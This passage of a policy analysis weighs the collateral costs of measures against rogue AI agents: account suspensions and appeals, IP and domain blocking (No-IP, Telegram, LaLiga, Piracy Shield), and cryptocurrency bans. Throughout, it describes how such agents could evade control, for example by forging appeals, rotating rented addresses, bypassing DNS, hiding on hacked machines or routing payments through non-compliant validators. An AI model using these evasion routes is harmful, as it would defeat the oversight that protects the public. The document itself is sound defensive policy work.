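Small firms can lose a great deal when one account is suspended. In *Account Deactivated* (2026), a subscriber posting on OpenAI's forum said that a July ban had cut off more than 30 custom chatbots and 15 agents used in daily business. In *Account Deactivated in Error* (2026), a British developer suspected that OpenAI had reacted to the location of customers using the developer's apps. If so, the developer bore the consequences of other people's behaviour. A large company would be more likely to have a second supplier and a contact it could reach at the provider.

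People who use automation are the most likely to resemble rogue agents. One developer, in *Account Deactivated by Glitched Fraud System Post-Incident*, attributed their ban to repeated background requests from OpenAI's own coding tool. Security researchers have a similar problem because their work can look like an attack. 机器之心 mentions one researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering, then reinstated 11 days later with an apology. Suspending such users during an outbreak of rogue AI would lock out some of the people best able to help.

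### Making a mistake less costly

A provider can reduce the harm of each wrongful suspension as well as the number of them, and less harm per suspension can justify more aggressive detection. In the invented example, switching to the aggressive detector is worthwhile when a missed agent does at least 163 times the harm of a wrongful suspension. If gentler treatment cut the harm of each suspension by nine-tenths, the threshold would fall to about 16 times the harm of a suspension without that treatment.

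The simplest change is to restrict an account without deleting anything. A cloud provider could stop an account's servers and block new ones while keeping its stored files. A rogue agent would lose the computing power it runs on, and an innocent customer could resume work after review. The customer would still lose sales during the review, just as Californians missed weeks of payments even though the state could unfreeze their claims.

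Letting suspended users export their data would protect records they might need immediately. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, people on its individual plans can still log in to export their data after a ban under its Usage Policy. An OpenAI subscriber complained in *Pro 5x account deactivated on 2026/06/26* (2026) that they could not export anything after a ban. Export is riskier when the account holder may be a rogue agent, because the files could include its memory, its passwords or the model itself. A provider could release invoices, messages and documents at once and hold back programs, access keys and very large files until a person has reviewed the case.

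Faster appeals would help everyone who uses them, and they need not be prohibitively expensive. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. At ten minutes each, about 46 reviewers working eight hours a day could read them all. A sudden mass suspension would be harder to handle. California's backlog formed after an agency suspended first and arranged review capacity later. A provider could avoid some of the backlog by suspending accounts in batches no larger than its reviewers can handle, although any rogue agents in the later batches would have longer to act.

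Some users, such as hospitals, utilities, emergency services and payroll firms, cannot wait even a day for a suspension to be reviewed. Providers could register these organisations beforehand, verify a contact person at each, and review their suspensions first. Providers should still be able to suspend them, because otherwise an agent that broke into a hospital's account could hide there. However, the register would leave out the small suppliers on which these organisations depend.

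### Whether rogue agents would appeal too

One objection to appeals is that a rogue agent could file one as easily as a person could. It could write a convincing letter, forge documents and invent a business, much as the agent in the AI Security Institute's test invented human identities. An agent would also persist longer than most customers, and a large population of agents could overwhelm reviewers with appeals.

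Suppose all 6,000 rogue accounts caught by the aggressive detector appealed and reviewers wrongly restored 5% of them, or 300. If reviewers also restored 90% of the 500,000 innocent customers, 450,000 people would get their accounts back. That seems worthwhile unless one rogue account can do enormous damage. But if agents could appeal repeatedly, with the same 5% chance each time, about 64% would succeed within 20 attempts. Limiting everyone to one appeal would prevent this but would leave people with no recourse if their first appeal received only an automatic rejection. A better limit would guarantee human review of the first appeal and allow another only with new evidence.

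Reviewers can also ask for evidence that is hard to fabricate, such as years of payments from before the outbreak or confirmation from a bank that knows the customer. When an agent has hijacked a real customer's account, the appeal may help remove the agent, because the owner can prove their identity, change the passwords and shut down anything they did not start. Appeals can also help the provider link accounts if hundreds of supposedly unrelated businesses send similar explanations or the same forged document.

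Strict evidence rules are hardest to meet for new businesses and people without standard documents, who may already be more likely to be suspended by mistake. An in-person check at a post office or bank branch would help some of them, particularly if staff accepted several kinds of proof. An AI agent with money could hire someone to go in its place, but it would have to do this for each account, which is much harder than submitting another form.

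## Blocking addresses and seizing domains that innocent sites share

Suspending a rogue agent's account requires the cooperation of the company that provides it. If that company refuses or is hard to find, a government can order internet providers to block the agent's address, or it can take over a domain name the agent uses. These measures often cause overblocking, which means cutting off legitimate sites or users because they share an address, domain or provider with the target.

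Every machine on the internet communicates through an IP address, a number that tells the network where to deliver data. People use domain names such as example.org instead, and the Domain Name System (DNS) looks up the address for each name. The older type of address, still very common, allows only about 4.3 billion combinations, so sites and people have to share them. Much of this sharing happens on content delivery networks, which serve websites from many locations to make them faster and may put thousands of unrelated sites behind one address. In *The unintended consequences of blocking IP addresses* (2022), Cloudflare, which runs one of the largest of these networks, compares blocking an address to stopping the post to a whole skyscraper.

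Internet users share addresses too. With carrier-grade NAT (network address translation), an internet provider puts hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind one address, usually without their knowledge. If a rogue agent ran on one subscriber's hacked computer, a website that blocked that computer's address would also block every other subscriber who shared it.

### How many sites or users one address serves

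A simple estimate of the harm is:

expected overblocking = addresses blocked × legitimate users per address

The same formula works for websites, but the second number varies enormously. Cloudflare looked up 255 million domain names in 2022 and found them on about 16 million addresses, an average of 16 names each. Fewer than ten of those addresses together served about 51 million names, while 44% appeared to serve only one. Blocking an address at random would therefore usually do little harm. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) found that almost half of the addresses it examined from real security blocklists hosted a single domain, and concluded that the best lists caused minimal collateral damage.

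The average is of little use when the target sits on a content delivery network. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a nonprofit that measures censorship through volunteers' devices, studied Spain's blocking of pirated football streams in *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*. Its figures for three providers differ by a factor of several thousand:

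| Provider | Addresses blocked | Domains affected | Domains per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squarespace | 1 | 18,592 | 18,592 |
| Cloudflare (main network) | 2,218 | 501,305 | about 226 |
| Amazon (main network) | 4,286 | 11,647 | about 2.7 |

Squarespace and Cloudflare put many customers behind a few addresses, while Amazon usually gives each customer separate ones. To predict the damage from a block, an official would therefore have to add up the sites on each blocked address instead of multiplying the number of addresses by an average. Even that total would overstate the damage if some of the sites also had an unblocked address.

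The best evidence on shared home and mobile connections comes from Cloudflare's own traffic. Giotsas and Fayed's *One IP address, many users* (2025) described a classifier that recognised carrier-grade NAT addresses, which many subscribers share, with about 98% accuracy. On average, 7% of requests from these addresses looked automated, compared with 13.1% from other addresses. But a thousand people browsing normally through one address can together send enough requests to look like an attack, and Cloudflare's customers, who set their own rules, limited traffic from the shared addresses three times as often as traffic from others.

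This mostly affects people in poorer countries, because North American and European organisations received the largest blocks of addresses decades ago. Giotsas and Fayed found that networks in Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia rely most on sharing, and that Africa probably has the most people per shared address. They did not count wrongful blocks by country, but the formula suggests how unequal the harm could be. Blocking 1,000 addresses that each serve 500 subscribers would cut off about 499,000 innocent customers to stop 1,000 agents. Where every household has its own address, the same order would affect only the 1,000 households with an infected computer.

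### Two domain seizures

Seizing a domain also takes down every subdomain under it. In February 2011, US authorities seized ten domains in an operation against child sexual abuse images. One was mooo.com, where the provider FreeDNS let the public create subdomains such as example.mooo.com. According to HuffPost's *U.S. Anti-Child Pornography Operation Accidentally Shuts Down 84,000 Sites*, visitors to all 84,000 of these subdomains saw a government banner about child pornography. The authorities reversed the seizure after a day and a half and later called it inadvertent, but some visitors still saw the banner for another three days because computers store old DNS answers. Any illegal page under mooo.com also went offline, but its owner could have reopened it under another name almost immediately.

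In June 2014, Microsoft went to court over two botnets, which are networks of infected computers under a criminal's control. The botnets used names from No-IP, a company that provides a constant name for computers whose addresses keep changing. A judge let Microsoft take over 23 of No-IP's domains without notifying No-IP. Microsoft planned to block the malicious names and let the rest through, but its servers couldn't handle the traffic. In *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014), No-IP reported that nearly 5 million names stopped working and 1.8 million customer sites and devices became unreachable. One affected customer had been using cameras to check on an infirm mother who lived alone.

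The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, counted just over 18,000 botnet names, which meant that 99.6% of the names Microsoft seized were not botnet names. Lemos (2014) reported in *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* that Microsoft returned the domains within three days, but the last users waited nearly a week to get back online.

EFF acknowledged that the seizure took down the botnets, and the security firm Kaspersky found that it affected at least a quarter of the advanced hacking groups the firm was tracking in some way. But Kaspersky's researchers expected these groups to switch to hacked websites and direct IP addresses, according to Securelist's *Microsoft seizes 22 NO-IP domains*. The researchers also lost two names they had been using to find and warn victims.

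Botnets and rogue AI populations both run on many machines that belong to other people. An ordinary botnet needs orders from its operator, so it becomes largely useless once the domain names it uses to receive them stop working. But an AI agent that lost contact with its other copies could keep operating alone.

### Russia's pursuit of Telegram

In April 2018, Russia tried to block the messaging app Telegram for refusing to give the security services its encryption keys. Telegram moved to new addresses at Amazon and Google, and the regulator, Roskomnadzor, then blocked whole networks. Within days it had blocked about 16 million addresses, according to experts cited by Courthouse News. The regulator's head admitted that some of the networks contained more than half a million addresses used by unrelated, law-abiding companies. Language schools and car dealerships lost their online services,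 and Fortune (2020) reports that universities and national media were also affected.

Roskomnadzor eventually stopped blocking addresses by the million to avoid paralysing the entire Russian internet, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). It lifted its ban on Telegram in June 2020. By then, Telegram's Russian audience had grown from about 15 million to 30 million, Pigman (2020) notes in *In memoriam*, and about 650,000 addresses were still on the blocklist.

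Russia has since become much better at blocking Telegram. It installed equipment on every internet provider's network to recognise apps by their traffic patterns instead of their addresses, according to Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026). In early April 2026, Telegram's availability to people without a VPN (a service that reroutes traffic) fell to 5%. But at least 40% of Russian internet users now have a VPN, according to OSW's *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026), and Telegram's founder said it had more than 50 million daily users in the country.

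The newer method causes collateral damage too. Banking apps failed across much of Russia that month, and industry sources cited by TechSpot (2026) suspected that VPN filtering was the cause. Inspecting traffic would probably work less well against rogue agents, because an agent that browses websites or rents servers produces the same encrypted web traffic as an office worker. Telegram also had to stay reachable by millions of people, so Roskomnadzor could find its new addresses by using the app, whereas a rogue agent could reveal its address only to a few copies of itself. However, Amazon and Google would have strong reasons to help remove a rogue AI, even though they were willing to keep renting servers to Telegram.

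### Blocking for copyright holders in Austria and Spain

Austria made a much smaller and shorter mistake in August 2022, when a court order to block 14 websites accused of copyright infringement led internet providers to block 11 Cloudflare addresses as well. Thousands of other sites became unreachable in Austria for two days, and Cloudflare learned why from the media. The country's telecoms regulator ruled in August 2023 that an address block had violated EU net neutrality law. Copyright holders would have to rely on DNS blocks from then on, the regulator said, according to TorrentFreak (2023). It left the existing DNS blocks in place, so the targeted sites stayed blocked for anyone who used their internet provider's DNS service.

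In Spain, by contrast, a Barcelona court ordered address blocks in December 2024 at the request of the football league LaLiga, and internet providers have applied them during matches since February 2025. OONI found that 7,441 addresses were unreachable at some point between January and June 2026, affecting about 554,500 of the 9.2 million domains it checked. During most matches, blocking 4 to 20 addresses affected more than 400,000 domains at once. The affected domains included those of Amnesty International chapters, the Australian Senate and a registry that software developers use to download code.

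Most providers lifted the blocks soon after each match. OONI counted domains rather than visitors, and few people in Spain would use the website of a US county. But its volunteers tested only some of the addresses, so the true number of affected domains may be higher.

In March 2025 the Barcelona court rejected challenges from Cloudflare and others, partly because they had neither proved nor quantified any damage (TorrentFreak, *Judge Confirms LaLiga's Right to Block Cloudflare in Pursuit of IPTV Pirates*). OONI's measurements came more than a year after the ruling. LaLiga's president, Javier Tebas, says over 35% of pirated content in Spain passes through Cloudflare despite thousands of takedown notices (Mathrubhumi, *La Liga and Cloudflare clash over online football piracy and internet blocking*).

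In February 2026 another court ordered the VPN companies NordVPN and Proton VPN to block 16 websites. It issued the order without hearing either company, according to ThaiCERT's *Spanish Court Orders NordVPN and ProtonVPN to Block LaLiga Piracy Websites* (2026). In May a judge refused to fine NordVPN for not complying. The company had argued that the addresses it received were often out of date before it could block them, according to TechNadu's *Spanish Court Refuses LaLiga's Request to Fine NordVPN Over IPTV Blocking Dispute*. The main case and Cloudflare's appeal to Spain's Constitutional Court are both still open.

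The match-day blocks have continued into the 2026–27 season. According to Coinerella's *First, You Got To Get Mad*, the original ruling lists 123 addresses but lets the applicants add "successor" addresses at their own discretion. That suggests the pirates have kept changing addresses. Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, argues that they do this while legitimate sites stay blocked. No measurement yet shows how many viewers the blocks have deterred.

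### Italy's blocklist and how errors persist

A blocklist lets many networks act on one decision, so a mistaken entry takes effect on all of them. Italy's Piracy Shield, which began operating in February 2024, lets copyright holders submit addresses and domain names that every Italian internet provider must block within 30 minutes. Neither the regulator nor the providers check a request first. In the first month, one mistaken entry made more than 40,000 sites on Cloudflare unreachable. That October, another entry blocked part of Google Drive and YouTube for several hours, and stored DNS answers prolonged the disruption into the next day.

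The regulator does not publish the list. Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues (2025), in *90th Minute*, found a leaked copy and checked it against public lookup tools. By June 2025 it contained 10,918 addresses, of which 98.6% were still blocked. They then inspected the working websites that these blocks affected and confirmed that 510, including those of a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery, had nothing to do with streaming. Another 665 unrelated sites had been affected earlier. Domains stayed affected for about 320 days on average.

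These figures are lower bounds, because the researchers counted only sites that still responded and had a clear purpose. Even so, Italy's thousands of blocked addresses seem to have affected far fewer sites at any one time than the handful of addresses blocked during a Spanish match. Apart from the Cloudflare incident, most of Italy's targets were at ordinary hosting companies, where fewer sites share each address. Italy's larger problem is that its blocks almost never expire.

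A permanent block on an IP address can harm someone who starts using the address long after the target has left. A Portuguese hosting company rented an address that Piracy Shield had blocked months earlier. In May 2024, 325 domains that depended on the address were disrupted for 16 days. The company didn't know about the block, but it asked for a new address after losing email contact with Italian customers. Sommese and colleagues also found that 250 blocked addresses on one leasing marketplace had already passed to new companies.

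Since October 2024, owners have been able to ask the regulator to lift a block, which can take up to five days. But the list is secret, so they may not know they are on it. Security blocklists can also be slow to remove addresses. *An Empirical Study of the I2P Anonymity Network and its Censorship Resistance* (2018) cites research showing that addresses seen relaying anonymous traffic sometimes stayed blocked for over a month.

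Piracy Shield's effect on piracy is uncertain. A study covered in TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* (2024) found some sign of a reduction, but a later article, *Sports Piracy Damages Soar in Italy Despite 'Piracy Shield' Blocking Efforts*, reported a limited effect and rising losses. Sommese and colleagues tracked 6,630 blocked domain names and found that 4,039 later pointed to at least one new address not on the list. Some of these changes may have been routine, but many were probably evasion.

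An emergency blocklist for rogue AI could also be misused. Sommese and colleagues warn that a hostile actor with access to Piracy Shield could order a block on critical infrastructure. An AI agent that stole a trusted reporter's password could do the same if the system blocked addresses within 30 minutes without any check.

### Narrower methods and what they give up

Blocking a domain name through DNS spares other sites at the same address. It is also quick, since a provider only has to change the answer its DNS service gives. Users can switch to another DNS service, but governments are starting to extend blocks to those services too. In July 2026, France's highest administrative court upheld an order that applied to Cloudflare's public DNS service, according to EU DisinfoLab (2026). A rogue agent could avoid the block more simply by having its copies contact each other by numerical address,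 without looking up a name.

Network equipment can also read the site name that a browser sends when it connects and cut off only that connection. This works even if the user has switched DNS services, but a newer technology called Encrypted Client Hello hides the name. TorrentFreak's *Did a Court Really Authorize Internet Service Providers to Block Cloudflare?* mentions a report that LaLiga and its broadcasting partner sought stronger blocking powers to counter this technology. Better encryption can therefore lead authorities to return to blocking addresses, which doesn't require the site name.

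Making blocks expire quickly shortens the harm to innocent people but doesn't reduce the number affected. Spain's blocks usually end with the match, yet each one still affects hundreds of thousands of domains. If Italy had lifted each block after a day, the Portuguese company would have received a usable address. But when blocks expire quickly, someone has to keep checking whether the target has returned. Those checks might have to continue for months with a rogue agent, which has no known end time as a football match does.

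Notifying the hosting company is the most precise method, because the company can shut down only the server or name involved. No-IP maintains that an email would have been enough to get the malicious names removed. Microsoft had argued for secrecy so that the botnets' operators could not act first, but as EFF points out, that did not justify not telling No-IP. Notice works badly when a hosting company ignores complaints, and waiting for a reply gives an agent time to copy itself elsewhere.

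Checking a report before blocking also takes time. Under the system France has used since 2022, copyright holders report a stream, the regulator verifies it, and internet providers block it for a limited period. Sommese and colleagues found few complaints about collateral damage there and think the time limits are probably the reason. France has nevertheless passed a bill that allows immediate blocking, because a check that finishes after the match ends doesn't help the broadcaster.

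A government could combine these methods by blocking domain names first, blocking addresses only for a few hours, and notifying the hosting company at the same time. It could also exempt addresses known to be shared, as the EU's intellectual property office recommends. But if the exemption were public, a rogue agent would know which addresses to use to avoid being blocked.

### When the target can rent a new address within minutes

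Suppose the authorities need 30 minutes to find and block each address an agent uses, and the agent needs five minutes to rent another. The agent would be online for 30 of every 35 minutes, or 86% of the time, and would use about 41 addresses a day. To keep it offline half the time, the authorities would have to find and block each address within five minutes.

A growing share of the harm would fall on innocent people. If 1,000 agents moved at this rate and the blocks were permanent, about 1.2 million addresses would be blocked after 30 days. Hosting companies would rent many of them to new customers, who would be cut off. If each block expired after a day, only about 41,000 addresses would be blocked at any time, and the expiry would help the agents only if they returned to their old addresses.

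Authorities that cannot keep up are tempted to block whole networks in advance, as Russia did. The damage depends on the type of network. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) examined a tool that helps people evade censorship through volunteers' internet connections. More than 80% of those connections were on internet providers' networks, and blocking those networks affected less than 10% of website domains. Blocking hosting networks affected more than 80% of domains but cut off fewer than 15% of the volunteers.

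Those figures would mislead a government targeting agents on hacked home computers. Home networks host few websites but serve many people, and with carrier-grade NAT, blocking one address could affect hundreds of them. Agents on rented servers would be in hosting networks, where blocking does the most harm to websites.

Blocking also leaves the agent's machine running. If one country's internet providers block an address, the agent loses contact with people and machines in that country but can still work, earn money and reach copies of itself elsewhere. To stop it, the company that rents out the machine has to switch the machine off and refuse to rent the agent another. The agent could turn to companies that don't check who their customers are, but it would still have to pay them.

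## Banning or restricting cryptocurrency

A government that can't find the machines a rogue agent rents could try to cut off the money that pays for them. Banks ask new customers for identification and can freeze their accounts. But a cryptocurrency wallet is little more than a public address for receiving money and a secret key for spending it, so software can create one instantly without anyone's permission.

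Bitcoin, Ethereum and similar systems are permissionless, meaning anyone can hold money, send it or help run the network without applying to a company or a government. To pay someone, the owner of a wallet signs the payment with the wallet's secret key and broadcasts it. Computers called validators (miners, in Bitcoin's case) check the payment and add it to the blockchain, a public record stored on thousands of computers. The record shows addresses and amounts but no names. According to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025), nobody can halt these payments without controlling most of the computers that run the network.

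*Self-Sovereign Agent* reports that OpenRouter and AI/ML API, which sell access to language models, already accept cryptocurrency, as do some cloud companies. But an agent could manage without a cryptocurrency wallet. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that AI agents already use ordinary financial services through software. Without cryptocurrency, a rogue agent would have to steal bank accounts or find people willing to open them, and banks try to detect both.

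A government could restrict cryptocurrency at four points:

| Measure | Who has to comply | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Barring banks and exchanges from dealing in it | Regulated companies | Payments between wallets; private trades |
| Banning possession or mining | Everyone in the country | Hidden wallets; mining abroad |
| Sanctioning particular contracts or addresses | People and companies under that government's jurisdiction | The contract itself; new addresses |
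| Making validators or internet providers refuse transactions | Whoever runs or connects the network | Payments through anyone who doesn't comply |

### Banking bans in India and Nigeria

Most people buy cryptocurrency through an exchange, a company that works much like an online stockbroker and needs its own bank account. In April 2018, the Reserve Bank of India ordered the institutions it regulates to stop serving anyone who dealt in virtual currencies, including existing customers. Conventus Law (2020) notes that the order did not expressly prohibit people from trading with one another, but Dewan and Naik (2020) say in *Let's Trade Crypto* that it had much the same effect as a trading ban.

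India's Supreme Court struck the order down in March 2020 in *Internet and Mobile Association of India v. Reserve Bank of India* (Ramasubramanian, 2020). The law firm AZB & Partners, in *Supreme Court Decision on Regulation of Virtual Currencies* (2020), explains that the order failed only on proportionality, because trading was legal and the Reserve Bank had not shown that dealing with exchanges had caused a loss to any bank or other institution it regulated. An outbreak of rogue AI would give a central bank a stronger reason to act, but it might face the same problem in court if the agents were harming hacked companies and not banks. A law that made the trading itself illegal would avoid part of this problem.

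In February 2021, Nigeria's central bank barred banks from dealing in cryptocurrency or processing cryptocurrency transactions for others, citing money laundering and terrorist financing, according to Reuters' *Nigeria central bank lifts ban on crypto trading* (2023). Banks also had to close accounts linked to cryptocurrency trading. New Lines Magazine's *The Rise and Fall of Cryptocurrency in Nigeria* adds that protesters had recently irritated the government by raising money in cryptocurrency after they lost access to banks.

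Nigerians moved to peer-to-peer trading, in which a buyer and seller find each other directly. The buyer sends naira by an ordinary bank transfer and the seller releases the coins, so the bank may see only a payment between two people. In the year to June 2023, Nigeria's cryptocurrency transactions grew by 9% to $56.7 billion, according to African Business' *Resistance is futile* (2024). The restriction may have slowed this growth, but it didn't stop the transactions.

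Nigeria's central bank lifted the restriction in December 2023. According to Semafor's *Why Nigeria embraced crypto regulation*, the bank cited "current global trends", though its governor had told the Senate in 2021 that cryptocurrency threatened the safety of the financial system. Banks may now open accounts for cryptocurrency businesses but still can't deal in cryptocurrency themselves.

### China's bans on trading and mining

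China got much faster results when it restricted trading in 2017. The yuan's share of worldwide Bitcoin trading fell from about 90% to less than 10% within days and approached zero by early 2018, according to *Corporate Finance in the Age of Fintech* (2025). Some of the trading moved elsewhere. *Energy Demand Unawareness and the Popularity of Bitcoin* (2022) cites increases of more than 25% in trading against the Korean won and 20% against the Japanese yen. Peer-to-peer trading inside China also rose, and some investors used VPNs to reach foreign exchanges.

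In 2021, China banned all cryptocurrency trading and mining. Miners run specialised computers that compete to add the next block of payments to Bitcoin's record, and they earn new coins when they win. China had once hosted more than 70% of the world's mining. Its recorded share fell to zero that summer, though some miners may have hidden. Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Mining Back In China Despite Ban* reports that the world's total mining power also crashed, then took many months to recover as miners moved their machines abroad.

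*Despite ban, Bitcoin mining continues in China* (Morris, 2022) reports, using University of Cambridge data, that China was back to 21% of the world's Bitcoin mining by December 2021, second only to the United States. China still had 14% in October 2025, when miners were taking advantage of cheap electricity and a boom in data centre construction, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. By then the worldwide total had passed 1,100 exahashes per second (an exahash is a billion billion guesses at Bitcoin's puzzle), according to Bitcoin News, which puts China's share at about 155 exahashes per second.

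Bitcoin kept processing payments throughout China's mining ban because it makes the mining puzzle easier when miners leave. A mining ban would therefore do little to a rogue agent, which doesn't need to mine. The Chinese case matters more as a test of enforcement. Mining takes warehouses full of machines that use enormous amounts of electricity, and China couldn't keep them out despite its strong grip on the economy. A ban on possession would be much harder to enforce, since a secret key fits in a line of text and an agent could hide copies on many machines.

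### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) that hides where money came from. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ether (Ethereum's currency), and later withdraws it to a new address. If 1,000 people have each deposited 1 ether, an observer has about a one in a thousand chance of guessing which deposit a withdrawal came from. A rogue AI population could use a service like this to hide which of its copies shared money.

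The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, alleging that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion. Its developers had already given up the power to change its contracts, so even they could not switch them off. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, covers the aftermath until December 2023.

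After the sanctions, Tornado Cash's average weekly transactions fell by 72%, and the number of new addresses making deposits fell from about 297 a week to 70. The main websites for using the service had gone offline, and some exchanges had begun to block money connected with it. But the contracts still worked, and three of the four pools that Brownworth and colleagues examined held more ether on average than before the sanctions. They take this as a sign that Tornado Cash remained viable.

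The recovery looks weaker when measured by the amount of money in the pools. The largest pool, which takes deposits of 100 ether, held about 4,300 ether less than its earlier average, while the other three together gained only about 2,400. The earlier average also includes early 2020, when the pools were still filling up, which makes later balances look better by comparison.

A federal judge upheld the sanctions in August 2023, but the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in November 2024 that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts were not property the Treasury could block, because nobody could own or control them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. Lawyers could raise a similar objection to sanctions on a rogue agent that had no owner, although money in a wallet the agent controlled might be easier to treat as property.

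### Refusing to process payments

The Tornado Cash case also shows that a blockchain can keep processing transactions that some of the companies running it refuse. On Ethereum, companies called builders usually choose the transactions that go into each block, and validators then choose among the builders' blocks. After the August 2023 ruling, builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Most of the Tornado Cash transactions that still went through were processed by a single company, Titan Builder, which produced 10.6% of blocks.

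That was enough to keep the payments moving. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so if a share s of blocks accepts a payment, the average wait is roughly:

wait = 12 seconds / s

When 10.6% of blocks accept the payment, the wait is just under two minutes. At 1%, it would be about 20 minutes, which is no obstacle to an agent paying a monthly server bill.

Brownworth and colleagues nevertheless consider the system fragile because so few companies kept it open to Tornado Cash transactions. Blocks with these transactions earned lower fees than others, so the companies were probably acting on principle, and a clearer law might have changed their minds. Validators could go further and refuse to build on any block that contained a forbidden payment. If most did, those blocks would drop out of the record. Two operators accounted for 40% of the validators' blocks, so a government would not have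 to persuade thousands of people, but no such effort took place.

Rogue agents would be harder to target than Tornado Cash, whose addresses never changed, because they could use a new address for every payment. Validators could refuse any money that had ever passed through a known rogue address, but this would also penalise the shops and freelancers the agents had paid, and everyone those people had paid since. Internet providers could instead try to block connections to Ethereum, but an agent would need to reach only one of the roughly 7,500 computers that kept its records, perhaps through an encrypted connection abroad.

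Stablecoins are easier to control. A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually one dollar. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, can freeze it at particular addresses, as it did at the sanctioned Tornado Cash addresses in 2022. The research firm Keyrock found that 98.6% of payments by AI agents use USDC, according to Coin Insider. A rogue agent could switch to a currency with no issuer, but its savings would fluctuate in value, and fewer sellers might accept that currency.

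### Who else depends on cryptocurrency

A blanket ban on cryptocurrency would mostly affect payments that have nothing to do with AI. Businesses paid each other $226 billion in stablecoins in 2025, according to a McKinsey estimate in Stablecoin Insider. That was about 60% of all stablecoin payments, which implies a total of about $377 billion. Keyrock counted only $73 million in payments by AI agents between May 2025 and April 2026, so the total was more than 5,000 times what known agents spent.

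Many lawful agents pay through x402, a system that lets software pay for web services as it uses them. Estimates of their spending vary. KPMG's *The next era of payments* gives a total of $43.57 million by February 2026, from 417,000 buyers to 83,000 sellers. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts the total since May 2025 at about $15 million, after adjustments. Each buyer counted may be just a wallet, and one person can have many wallets. These agents could not simply switch to bank cards, because 76% of their payments are smaller than the fixed 30-cent fee common on card transactions.

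The number of households that would suffer is harder to estimate. In a survey by the exchange KuCoin, 35% of Nigerians aged 18 to 60 said they traded or invested in cryptocurrency, but KuCoin has an interest in reporting a high number. *What Do Bitcoin Premiums Measure?* (Niu, 2024) offers better evidence of why people use cryptocurrency, based on 40.8 million trades on LocalBitcoins, a peer-to-peer site that closed in 2023. After Argentina restricted purchases of foreign currency in 2019, daily trades there rose from about 140 to more than 800 by mid-2020. Argentines who feared that the peso would lose value had few other ways to get dollars.

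Migrants may also use cryptocurrency to send money home more cheaply. In countries with tight capital controls and managed exchange rates, sending $500 through conventional services cost an average of 5.3%, or about $26. LocalBitcoins charged 1%, although users also faced network fees and unfavourable prices. Some people who avoid currency controls this way break their own country's law, so governments would disagree about how many count as legitimate users.

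### Whether a ban could make computing unaffordable

Supporters of a ban could reply that it doesn't have to stop every payment. It would be enough to make turning cryptocurrency into computing so expensive that rogue agents went broke. *Self-Sovereign Agent* gives the basic condition: an agent can fund itself only if its expected income covers its running costs. If R is its income in cryptocurrency, C its costs, and c the share of income it loses in conversion, it survives when:

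(1 − c) × R ≥ C

One agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, but its creator has not said what it cost to run. At about $1 an hour, the price that the AI company MiniMax has reported for its M2.5 model, running an agent for a week would cost $168. An agent with that income and those costs could not cover its costs if it lost more than 16% of its income in conversion. An agent that could do better-paid work could absorb a larger loss.

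Even if agents stayed profitable under a partial ban, they might copy themselves too slowly to replace those the authorities remove. Suppose each agent earns $150 a day, spends $100 and needs $500 to set up a copy. It can afford one every 10 days. If the authorities remove the average agent after 20 days, the population grows. If agents lost 20% of their earnings in conversion, each would have only $20 a day left and would need 25 days to pay for a copy, so the population would shrink. This is the strongest argument for a partial ban, because a modest extra cost would shrink a population that takedowns alone could not. However, it assumes that agents pay for their computers. Agents that hack into other people's machines would avoid the extra cost because they would not need to pay for computing.

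It is also unclear whether a ban would impose a 20% loss. Niu found that in countries with tight capital controls and managed exchange rates, Bitcoin cost an average of 11% more than the official exchange rate implied, compared with 1% more elsewhere. The median premium in Iran was 168%. *Crypto as a Marketplace for Capital Flight* (Graf von Luckner, Koepke and Sgherri, 2024) explains that the buyer pays this premium and the seller receives it. An agent that earned Bitcoin and sold it in such a country would therefore profit from the restrictions.

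*Bitcoin Market Segmentation and Regulatory Effect* (Dufouleur, 2026) examines regulations in 28 countries and finds that partial bans, mostly on banks, widened the gap between local and US bitcoin prices. Local prices were generally lower in countries with these bans, so a rogue AI selling bitcoin there would receive less. But the rules had no significant effect in the short run, and a government facing a fast-growing population of rogue agents would need them to work quickly.

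Local prices matter only if the agent has to sell its coins for local money, and it can avoid this by finding a computing company that accepts them. A ban would be most effective if it made those companies scarce. An agent might then have to pay a middleman who rents servers with a bank card and resells them for cryptocurrency. The middleman could charge a high fee for the risk, particularly if cloud companies kept closing the accounts, but there is no good evidence of how high it would be.

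### Whether honest users would lose more than rogue agents

Opponents of a ban argue that it would harm honest users while rogue agents moved their business elsewhere. The strongest reason to expect this displacement is that honest users rely more on banks. A banking ban would block a Nigerian freelancer from exchanging stablecoin earnings for naira to pay rent, while an AI agent could still earn, save and pay for servers entirely in cryptocurrency.

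Agents could also get around a national ban more easily than people. A Chinese investor needed a VPN to reach a foreign exchange, and miners had to ship machines across borders, but an agent could buy from a company in another country without moving anything. Dufouleur names Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as countries that promote the industry, and concludes that national laws against money laundering are ineffective because users move to places that protect their anonymity. A ban would need the cooperation of countries that profit from allowing the industry.

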